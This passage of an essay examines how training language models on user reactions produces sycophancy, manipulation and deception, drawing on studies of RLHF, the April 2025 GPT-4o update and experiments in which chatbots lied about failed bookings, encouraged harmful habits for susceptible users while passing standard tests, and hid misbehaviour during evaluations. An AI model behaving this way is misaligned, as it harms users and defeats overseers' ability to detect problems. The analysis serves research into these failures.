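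The nearest thing to a search for words that act directly on the brain found sentences like "Turin loves me not, nor will." The sentences that drew the strongest responses tended to be surprising, ungrammatical or implausible, and the brain's language areas seem to have worked harder on them because they were difficult to understand. Among the ordinary sentences, how exciting people found a sentence had almost no relation to the brain's response, with a correlation of −0.03. A speaker who used this response as a measure of interest would soon be talking near-nonsense and would lose their listeners.

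Tuckute and colleagues also had a program rewrite sentences to raise the predicted response. The results often resembled lists of words. They raised the measured response by 57%, less than the existing sentences found by search, though only two people took part in this test. A program that is free to compose anything can easily produce sentences for which its predictions are no longer accurate.

According to *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, larger models match the brain's responses to language more closely. Today's models could therefore probably choose such sentences more accurately than GPT2-XL did, though they would still need a measure that tracks interest.

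### Whether people notice

Listeners might protect themselves by recognising what a speaker is doing. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 scenarios, each with two chatbot replies, one of which used a manipulative technique drawn from real incidents. The interviewers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative.

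People noticed blatant techniques. All but three spotted a reply that slipped in product recommendations, and as many objected to a role-play that turned sexual with a 14-year-old. But only 17 noticed the excessive flattery when the chatbot guessed far too high an IQ for the user, and only 19 noticed the padding when it gave an overlong answer to a simple coding question. Flattery and padding are among the most useful techniques for holding attention, and people often mistook them for politeness or thoroughness.

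Shi and colleagues report overall recognition as 310 of 374 cases in one place and an average of about 7.5 out of 11 in another. These rates don't agree, so the difference between blatant and subtle techniques is more reliable than the exact numbers. The interviews probably also overstate how much people notice in daily life, because the interviewers asked a question that invited suspicion and showed every manipulative reply beside a neutral one.

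In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognised a technique, they still preferred the manipulative reply. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way", and also liked a chatbot that suddenly asked personal questions, reasoning that someone who talks to a chatbot for fun wants to have fun. People who react this way may be right about what is good for them, since a bit of flattery does little harm. But a listener who enjoys a technique has no reason to guard against it, even after noticing it.

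### Whether a most interesting sequence exists

The comment that started the thought experiment imagined a sequence of words that maximises interest. Only a finite number of possible remarks are short enough to fit into an evening, so for any listener at any moment, at least one would score highest. But the highest score need not be extreme, just as the tallest person in the world is still within a few feet of average height.

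The top remark would also be very hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 words, so a speaker can't try them all, even in simulation. It has to predict which ones will work, and predictions about people are imperfect. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary succeeded 76% of the time against simulated players but only 70% against real ones. Tuckute and colleagues predicted brain responses that had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured ones, and estimated that even a perfect model would reach only 0.62, because people's brains differ and scans are noisy.

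Tiny changes to an image can make a machine misidentify it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes influence people too, but far less than they influence machines. Human attention to speech may be similarly resistant to manipulation, though we can't infer that from research on images alone.

Even a perfect remark would soon lose its effect, because people get used to things. The funniest joke is much less funny the third time. People also get bored with a subject, however well someone talks about it. To hold their attention, a speaker needs a steady supply of new material, and each piece has to work on a listener whom the previous ones have already changed. Even then, the speaker can't hold attention indefinitely, because the listener eventually has to sleep.

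People also differ in how easily they can be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed how adversaries steer people in two simple tasks of the kind that Dezfouli and colleagues used, and found that 36% of participants were resistant. If a third of people can resist a program that controls all the rewards in a game, it seems unlikely that a single speech could captivate everyone.

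But George and colleagues also found that they could partly predict a person's susceptibility from their earlier choices. A speaker could use such predictions to choose its targets or adapt its approach to each listener, so differences between people need not be an obstacle.

Live feedback helps the speaker even more. In the game with the two squares, the adversary saw every choice and adjusted its plans to the individual player. A conversational AI can likewise notice that a listener's replies are getting shorter and change the subject. It only has to predict the listener's next reaction, not an hour of reactions in advance, and it can correct its mistakes. This makes habituation and boredom much less of a problem, because the speaker can move on as soon as they set in.

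The speaker can learn only so much from a listener's replies. A listener who replies 100 times in an evening gives it 100 observations, far fewer than the million drafts in the speech model. The speaker can fill the gap with what it knows about other people, but then it is relying on imperfect prediction again. So a fixed string of words that captures the attention of anyone who hears it seems very unlikely. A speaker that adapts to one person over many evenings is much more plausible, and it would probably do better than any fixed string.

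The freedom to leave protects listeners, but how much depends on what they could do instead. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the longest session a user will accept is inversely proportional to $W$, the value of their alternatives. Halving that value raises the limit in the first example from 15 items to 30. A lonely person with a free evening can be held twice as long as someone with friends waiting, even though they make a sensible choice each time they come back.

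### A harm that needs less skill

A speaker would have to overcome all of these obstacles to be irresistible, but it can reliably leave people worse off than they would choose to be just by keeping them listening a little too long.

The example from the model shows that a speaker doesn't have to be irresistible for the listener to lose most of the benefit of a conversation. Suppose each item lasts three minutes. With no moreishness, the listener stays for half an hour and gets a welfare of 5. With $p$ at 0.8, the listener stays for 42 minutes and gets a welfare of 1. The listener stays only 12 minutes longer and still leaves without any help.

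To test whether a speaker is holding people's attention without serving them, one could ask them before any conversation starts which of two speakers they would like to talk to and for how long. If they keep choosing the speaker who lets them go after half an hour but keep staying longer with the other, the other is serving them badly by their own standards. Their answers could be wrong, though. People may choose the speaker they think they ought to like, and sometimes they are glad they stayed longer than they had planned.

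This weaker harm would also be easy to miss, because each evening looks normal and the speaker's recorded conversations get longer and longer, as they would if the speaker were serving listeners well. Abrupt departures may be the best warning. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users, which makes little sense if the time they spent on the platform showed how much they liked it.

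## What language models learn when trained on human reactions

A speaker with the skill to keep people listening too long does no harm unless it uses that skill. Whether an AI would use its skill to be interesting depends on what developers reward, and one thing they reward is how people react to a model's output.

### How a reaction becomes a goal

Suppose a company wants people to like its chatbot. A user asks about a plan to open a bakery, the chatbot calls the plan exciting, and the user clicks thumbs up. Another user gets a blunter answer and clicks thumbs down. The company trains a reward model on many thousands of such clicks to predict how users will react to a response. The chatbot then writes responses to new questions, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. The company releases the new version, collects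 more clicks, and repeats the process.

If users click thumbs up a little more often when a chatbot praises their plans, praise scores higher in training and the chatbot learns to praise more. This happens without anyone asking for flattery, and the chatbot doesn't need a model of why praise works. The result is *sycophancy*, which means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful to them.

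Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard form, paid raters choose between pairs of responses, but thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, clicks and return visits can serve the same purpose.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated what this does to a model that sometimes agrees with users' mistakes. They assume that training maximises reward minus the usual penalty for drifting away from the base model. The ideal result is

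$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{base}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{base}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let a user state a false belief, and let $p$ be the base model's probability of agreeing. In the simplest case, every agreeing response earns $d$ more than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta d}$:

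$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\beta d}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the model initially agrees with the user's false belief 20% of the time and $d = 1$. After training, it agrees 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 83% with $\beta = 3$. If correcting the user scored 1 higher instead, the same two settings would cut agreement to 8% and 1%. So whether stronger training makes the model more or less truthful depends on whether raters prefer correction or agreement. A model that never agrees with the false belief won't start, because training multiplies the initial probability of agreeing, which is zero.

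Real rewards vary from one response to the next. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement then increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{\beta r}$ among the base model's responses. Under weak training, this depends on which kind of response earns more on average. Under strong training, the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh a higher average reward for correcting responses. A reward that is safe under weak training can therefore become unsafe under strong training, much as the speech norm does.

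Researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring response from larger sets made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Although human reactions rewarded the truth on most prompts, a model that had gone through full RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than it had before.

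Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that this bias toward agreement is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's users are a riskier signal than ratings from paid strangers, because users are always judging answers to their own questions.

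### How much of the sycophancy comes from reactions

Sycophancy also has sources other than human reactions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. A model usually learns first to predict text, then to imitate example responses, and then to produce responses that people or other judges prefer. Yang and colleagues measured how often each copy dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it adopted the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

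After the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the self-image test, the imitation stage raised the average score from 47% to 78%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame than human preferences.

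This is good evidence that a developer could ignore users' reactions and still end up with a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that reactions have little effect. Before the preference stage, one score was already 92% and two more were above 80%, which limited how far they could rise. The models also learned from prepared pairs of better and worse responses, not from the clicks of people who had asked the questions. And preferences can enter the imitation stage indirectly, because developers often take example responses from existing models, which may already have learned to please people.

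The two findings are also compatible. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the early stages set $p$, and training on reactions then raises or lowers it.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and said that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. This was an early assessment and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so they are a likely but unproven cause of the sycophancy.

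The new version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. In the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

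OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It later called that decision wrong. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimated that a release like this involves hundreds of separate measurements.

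Hundreds of measurements can still miss a problem that none of them was designed to detect. The trial with users was also flawed because it judged the model partly by thumbs ratings, which the training had just used as a reward. A model that had become better at pleasing people would do better in such a trial, whether or not it had become more useful to them.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, though someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may sincerely report being satisfied with it for years.

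*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a later investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI called the version HH. According to four employees, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. The Decoder's summary of the investigation says that management approved the release to prioritise engagement.

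If the employees are right, users' reactions shaped ChatGPT twice. The training software used their clicks to adjust the model, and then managers used their return visits to decide which version to release. The second kind of selection needs no reward model and doesn't appear in the training code, so a company that never rewarded engagement in training could still select for it by testing several versions and keeping the one that brings the most people back.

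The rollback removed only the most obvious sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the restored version from March had problems of its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that company leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Users objected to absurd praise within days, but many apparently accepted milder praise. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had this problem and that there was no easy fix.

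### Two models that competed for likes, votes and sales

The GPT-4o update combined too many changes to show what rewarding a single reaction does. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this directly with two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the models write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Every task included an instruction to stay true to the source. For posts, for example, the goal was to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

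The model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people read both and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20 from short character descriptions, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the first model to write texts more like the ones the majority chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people would say about the two versions.

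Finally, they ran the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and had GPT-4o check the resulting texts for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
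| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+13%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+9%) |
| Added figures in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Posts that encourage unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
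| Added figures in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The largest change was in Qwen's posts. After training on choices and comments, Qwen wrote posts that won 57.5% of contests against posts by the untrained Qwen. The share of posts with what El and Zou call disinformation almost tripled, rising about three percentage points, from roughly 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

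Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of contests, while the number containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57. Both models ended up with disinformation in about 5% of their posts, perhaps because the simulated readers liked a certain amount of numerical detail.

"Disinformation" is a strong word for what the check measured. It flagged any number that wasn't in the source text, even a correct one, and missed false claims that had no numbers. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78. Still, human checkers agreed with 88 of 100 labels.

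*Moloch's Bargain* shows a weaker link between winning and misbehaving than its title implies. When Qwen trained on choices alone, its misleading sales pitches rose by 57%, but that was only about five more pitches in 1,024, and its win rate barely moved from 50%. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another. For example, Llama's sales gain of 6.3 points came from training on choices, while the 14% rise in misleading pitches came from training on choices and comments. Only the abstract's social media figures describe a single model.

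El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests and produced more populist language and more misleading pitches. But on average they didn't add more figures to speeches, and they encouraged unsafe acts slightly less. The effects of training on reactions therefore depend a good deal on who is reacting.

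In the one test with real people, 38 participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after it was trained on choices and comments. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. El and Zou treated the comparisons as independent, but each participant made many of them and there were only 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than their statistics imply.

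This test shows that real people can like what simulated people like, but not that the improvement came from deception. Training added only about three misleading pitches in 1,024, far too few to explain a gain of six points. Most of the gain must have come from something the check didn't flag, which could be better writing or subtler manipulation.

These experiments also involved little optimisation. If an audience ranked texts consistently, a writer who always submitted the better of two drafts would beat a writer with one draft two-thirds of the time. No trained model beat its untrained version in more than 59% of contests. Disagreement among the simulated people may explain part of the gap, but the training that produced the harms in the table plainly did not make the models extraordinary writers.

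### Learning whom to manipulate

In *Moloch's Bargain*, everyone in the audience read the same text. A chatbot can give each user a different answer, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training on feedback can make it do so harmfully.

Researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people who wanted to return to something harmful, such as drug use. In another, it tried to book a ticket with software that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful habits and telling users that their bookings had gone through.

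At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, because many people would thank a therapist for a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. When just 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information it received. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

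This would be very hard to notice from outside. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. When Williams and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning first, the reasoning almost always justified harmful responses as good for the user.

They also tried two repairs. Mixing in safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to stop the harmful responses, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other repair used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy that a commenter asked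 Shah about.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harm, so we can't estimate from the results how many real people would do the same. The results do show that a model can learn harmful behavior when only a small percentage of users reward it. Among hundreds of millions of users, even one in a thousand would be a large group, though Williams and colleagues did not test a share that small in the result described here.

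The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimise over up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. Training a chatbot to steer one person over many evenings would require better methods than theirs.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied whether a model can learn to look right without being right. People judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, and the experimenters compared their judgements with the correct answers. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a text and by 18% for computer programs. The study took 150 hours of human work. It used ordinary training methods, and nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception.

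A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. A chatbot often has a lot of information about its user, which makes users easier to exploit than raters in this respect.

### Harm without a broken norm

The maximally interesting speaker obeys every norm, but much of the misbehaviour in these experiments would break an ordinary norm against deceiving people. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention that material. Claiming to have booked a ticket when the booking failed is a lie. These cases show that training on reactions can overcome both safety training and an instruction to be truthful. They also support premise 4 of the argument, since the models turned their abilities towards winning approval.

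The populist speeches fit the thought experiment better. GPT-4o checked the speeches for charged phrases such as "the system is broken". Candidates are free to use such phrases, and a speech can contain several and still be faithful to the candidate's biography. The rise in populism was also one of the more reliable increases in *Moloch's Bargain*, appearing with both models and both kinds of audience. It is debatable whether this rise counts as harm. El and Zou accept that populism can reflect genuine public feeling, but they object to a model adopting it merely because it wins votes.

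Human norms are also permissive about flattery. Most people would not punish a man for telling a friend that her mediocre bakery plan is wonderful. His praise usually does little damage because she will also hear from her sister, her bank and perhaps a rival baker. But a chatbot can praise the plan every evening and answer each doubt that the others raise. OpenAI's written rules for its models are stricter than these norms and discourage sycophancy, so the April 2025 update went against the company's own policy.

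Some evidence suggests that this permitted behaviour is common and can do harm. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026), an essay written with an AI model, describes research by Cheng, Lee and Jurafsky in which 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Users who received this affirmation were less willing to take responsibility for what they had done. According to the title of a paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

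The closest match to the speech norm comes from Chai Research, a company that runs chatbots for casual conversation and set out to make them engaging. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) at Chai describe training a reward model on records of how users had interacted with the chatbots. They used it to reject low-scoring candidate replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the number of users who came back by more than 30%.

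The users had come for entertaining conversation, and the method selected replies that kept them talking, which didn't require false claims. The underlying model, GPT-J, was weak, with only 6 billion parameters, and the search was limited because filtering could only choose among replies the model generated. If so little selection can lengthen conversations this much, a more capable model could presumably lengthen them considerably more.

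Longer conversations aren't evidence of harm, since people in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can stay for good or bad reasons. Return visits are slightly better evidence of benefit, though many people return to things they wish they used less. Irvine and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that developers can and do optimise for attention, but it doesn't show whether users were better off for the extra attention they gave.

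*Blending Is All You Need* (2024) measures engagement with chatbots by the average time each user spends, on the assumption that high-quality conversations are likely to keep people longer. The same assumption makes the speech norm look harmless, and it is usually right among human speakers.

Developers have good reasons to concentrate on lies first, since false claims are relatively easy to define and check. But the booking chatbot suggests that better filters could shift more of the harm from speech that people already condemn to speech that their norms allow. After the filter removed its lies, the chatbot was still trained on the same reward, so it learned to get the same approval with a remark about the weather.

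## Rewriting norms for actors more capable than humans

With a quantilizer, developers leave the speech norm as it is and build speakers that search less hard. A community could instead change the norm by forbidding the harmful speech, telling speakers to follow the norm's purpose, holding more capable speakers to a higher standard, or restricting how anyone may influence a listener.

### Forbidding the harmful speech

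Suppose an AI keeps somebody up until dawn by ending every story on a cliffhanger, and the community forbids cliffhangers. The AI's goal is still to hold attention, so it tells two stories at once and switches whenever one gets exciting. When the community forbids that too, the AI invites listeners to help it solve a murder mystery. Each new trick is the *nearest unblocked strategy*, meaning the closest alternative to the forbidden trick that the rules still allow.

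Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates the problem through the example of an AI that aims to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. When its programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They penalize that, so it plans to use cocaine instead, then to invent a drug that nobody has listed, then to pay humans to administer heroin, and later to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After some of these penalties, the AI seems to behave well until it becomes capable enough to think of something new.

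The problem arises when an AI searches for whatever serves its goal, has too many options for anyone to check, and works for people who can't define exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because a designer can check that none of the other eight squares has the same effect, but nobody can check everything an AI might say in an evening.

A commenter under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave a real example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko won a tournament in 1981 with an odd fleet. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a different odd fleet. The organisers then told Lenat they would stop holding the tournament if he entered again.

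The speech model gives an idea of how accurate a ban would have to be. Without a ban, the speaker who compares a million utterances picks a harmful one 99.995% of the time. If a ban catches nine in ten of the harmful utterances, at random, the speaker still picks a harmful one 63% of the time, and the listener's expected benefit is −5.1. If the ban catches 99 in 100, the speaker picks a harmful one about 10% of the time, and the expected benefit is 2.1. But every tenfold increase in the number of utterances compared cancels a tenfold cut in the share of harmful utterances the ban misses, so a speaker who compares a hundred million picks a harmful one 99.995% of the time even under the better ban.

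This is a numerical version of Shah's answer that norms would have to change about as fast as the world does. It probably overstates how well the ban would work, because the gaps in a real ban wouldn't be random. An AI trained while the ban is in force would learn where they are.

People already build systems much like one that maximises something subject to a list of exceptions. Chai Research selected replies for how long they kept users talking, and the booking chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues changed its tactics when a filter removed its lies. One commenter on Arbital thought reasonable people wouldn't build such a system, since designs of this kind look hopeless for many reasons.

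Arbital suggests listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. A community could allow AI systems to help only with recipes, homework and tax returns. This would prevent most of the harm, but it would also end the permission to say what one likes. A homework tutor could also still make its lessons so engaging that students find it too hard to stop.

### Following the purpose of the norm

A speaker that understood why people encourage interesting talk might not need a list of forbidden tricks. Tan Zhi-Xuan developed this idea in a 2022 talk, "What Should AI Owe To Us?" Much AI alignment research aims to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan proposed aiming instead for norms that people could justify to one another, with different norms for different roles. For example, a personal assistant should protect its user's privacy, while an energy grid should treat all citizens fairly.

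Zhi-Xuan described three levels of compliance. In mere compliance, an AI follows the wording of a norm, and under the speech norm it may become the maximally interesting speaker. In wilful compliance, it also works out the unspoken terms, as the woman carrying boxes works out that she shouldn't break the vase. In enlightened compliance, it understands what a norm is for and can help people revise it when circumstances change.

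The talk also contains a way to find an unspoken term that nobody has had to enforce, which is for the AI to ask what would happen if everyone acted as it plans to. Zhi-Xuan used this reasoning against the unlimited pursuit of power and resources, which would exhaust shared resources or lead to harmful conflict if everyone did it. Attention is also limited, so if every speaker tried to hold every listener for as long as possible, people would have no time left to act on what they heard. An AI could work this out without knowing what each listener values, but it couldn't use the argument to decide when to stop, because keeping someone for 42 minutes instead of 30 doesn't exhaust anything.

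Zhi-Xuan also pointed out that some qualities don't lend themselves to maximising. Someone who tries to make a weird picture ever weirder usually ends up with one that is weird in a different way. If an AI treated interestingness like this, as a quality its talk should have, it would have no reason to look for the most interesting sentence.

A commenter liked enlightened compliance but thought everything short of it would be awful, because an AI that reads norms literally will behave like a bad lawyer. On this view, good outcomes depend much more on the understanding that sets enlightened compliance apart than on the norms themselves, and acquiring that understanding takes basically the same computation as learning human values. If that is right, Shah's proposal loses its main advantage, that norms are easier to learn than values.

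Zhi-Xuan replied that most uses of AI come with restrictions on seeking power, and that an AI can learn these from people's behaviour and judgements without learning everyone's preferences. That seems plausible for power-seeking, which people have had a lot of practice objecting to. The commenter is closer to the truth about the speech norm, because it exists to benefit the listener, and an AI that knew what benefits each listener would already know much of what they value.

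Still, an AI could avoid much harm with less knowledge than that. Zhi-Xuan wanted AI systems to stay uncertain about what norms require and to ask people in doubtful cases. A speaker could ask at the start how long the listener wants to talk, and stop at that time. This would prevent many overlong evenings, though it would also cut short some that the listener would have been glad to continue. Asking helps only while the AI uses the norm's purpose to decide when to stop. If developers made the AI's estimate of benefit its new target, optimizing hard for that target would exploit the errors in the estimate.

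The same commenter worried that human norms may assume a balance between people's ability to persuade and their ability to resist persuasion, and that AI would upset it. Zhi-Xuan expected AI to assist people in existing jobs for some time, which would give people time to adjust the norms gradually, but conceded that the worry would be very relevant if the transition were sharper. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters suggest that the balance has begun to shift, at least in typed conversation.

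### Duties that grow with ability

Communities often ask more of people who have more power over others. A doctor must explain the risks of an operation, because the patient usually can't work them out. A trustee who buys property from the trust may have to give it back even if the price was fair, because the people the trust serves can't easily check what the trustee knew.

English law applies a similar idea to influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, taken a vow of poverty and given large sums to its superior. Its rules forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. The Court of Appeal didn't think the superior had acted dishonestly. But because the superior had such a hold over the woman, the law presumed undue influence, and the superior had to show that the woman had given freely. The woman still lost, because she had waited about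 six years after leaving to sue.

A community could apply a similar presumption to AI systems that hold attention better than people can. The company running such a system would have to show that listeners stay by choice and are better off for it, or else weaken the system. Under the ordinary norm, an unhappy listener has to notice the harm, complain and persuade others. The presumption moves that work to the company, which has records of every conversation and can run experiments.

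This could catch both the irresistible speaker and the one that keeps people a little too long. A company could let people choose in advance between its system and a less absorbing one, then compare their choices with how long they stayed. The rule would have to define ability broadly, though, because a threshold based only on the skill of a single message would miss the advantages of writing fast and talking to many people at once.

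Some of the burden would fall on good speakers. An excellent AI tutor would also hold attention unusually well, so its makers would have to pay for trials before children could use it. The rule also gives developers a reason to make their systems look weak in tests. The February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of an AI that learns to recognise an evaluation and suspends its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends.

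### Asking speakers to disclose their methods

A community could ask whether a speaker would be willing to tell listeners how it is trying to influence them, instead of measuring its ability. Immanuel Kant proposed a related test for politics in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, Claude should suspect that something has gone wrong if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

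The test works well on flattery and padding, which listeners often fail to notice. Praise is ruined if the speaker adds, "I'm praising your plan because people I praise come back more often." A listener who is told "I made this answer longer so that you would stay" wants a shorter one. But honest advice, such as a warning about a risk, becomes stronger when the speaker explains, "I'm telling you about this risk because you might lose your savings."

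But some harmless talk fails the test. A comedian who explains the punchline beforehand spoils the joke, so the test should be more lenient, such as whether the listener would mind learning about the method afterwards.

A worse problem is that compelling speech might pass a disclosure test. The maximally interesting speaker can say openly that it chose each sentence to keep people listening, and many would take that as a recommendation. The EU's AI Act addresses this kind of influence in a recital, an introductory passage that explains the law's aims. The recital includes techniques that people can't control or resist even when they are aware of them, so disclosing them doesn't protect people.

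An AI may also be unable to describe its method. Like the models that Williams and colleagues trained, it may explain its harmful responses as good for the user, and so pass the disclosure test without lying.

It would be more useful to ask the company, whose staff know what they rewarded and why they chose one version over another. For the GPT-4o update, an honest answer might have been that users clicked thumbs up and came back more often. The company could easily have disclosed this, and it would have told users something important.

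### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans placing on the EU market, putting into service or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to influence people in certain harmful ways. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

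The original proposal for the EU AI Act banned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. Another change extended the ban to systems that alter behaviour unintentionally. Legislators therefore blocked some of the related strategies before the law took effect.

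The ban extends to unintended effects. As the European Commission interprets the Act, it can therefore cover an AI that learns manipulative techniques because they earn more reward in RLHF. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate measures to prevent it.

National market surveillance authorities investigate, and they have to show that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it affects or, if the AI tailors its manipulation to individuals, of a particular person. They also need a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm, but they don't have to prove intent or wait for the harm to happen. A company can answer that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or that it had tested the system, built in safeguards and told users about its limitations.

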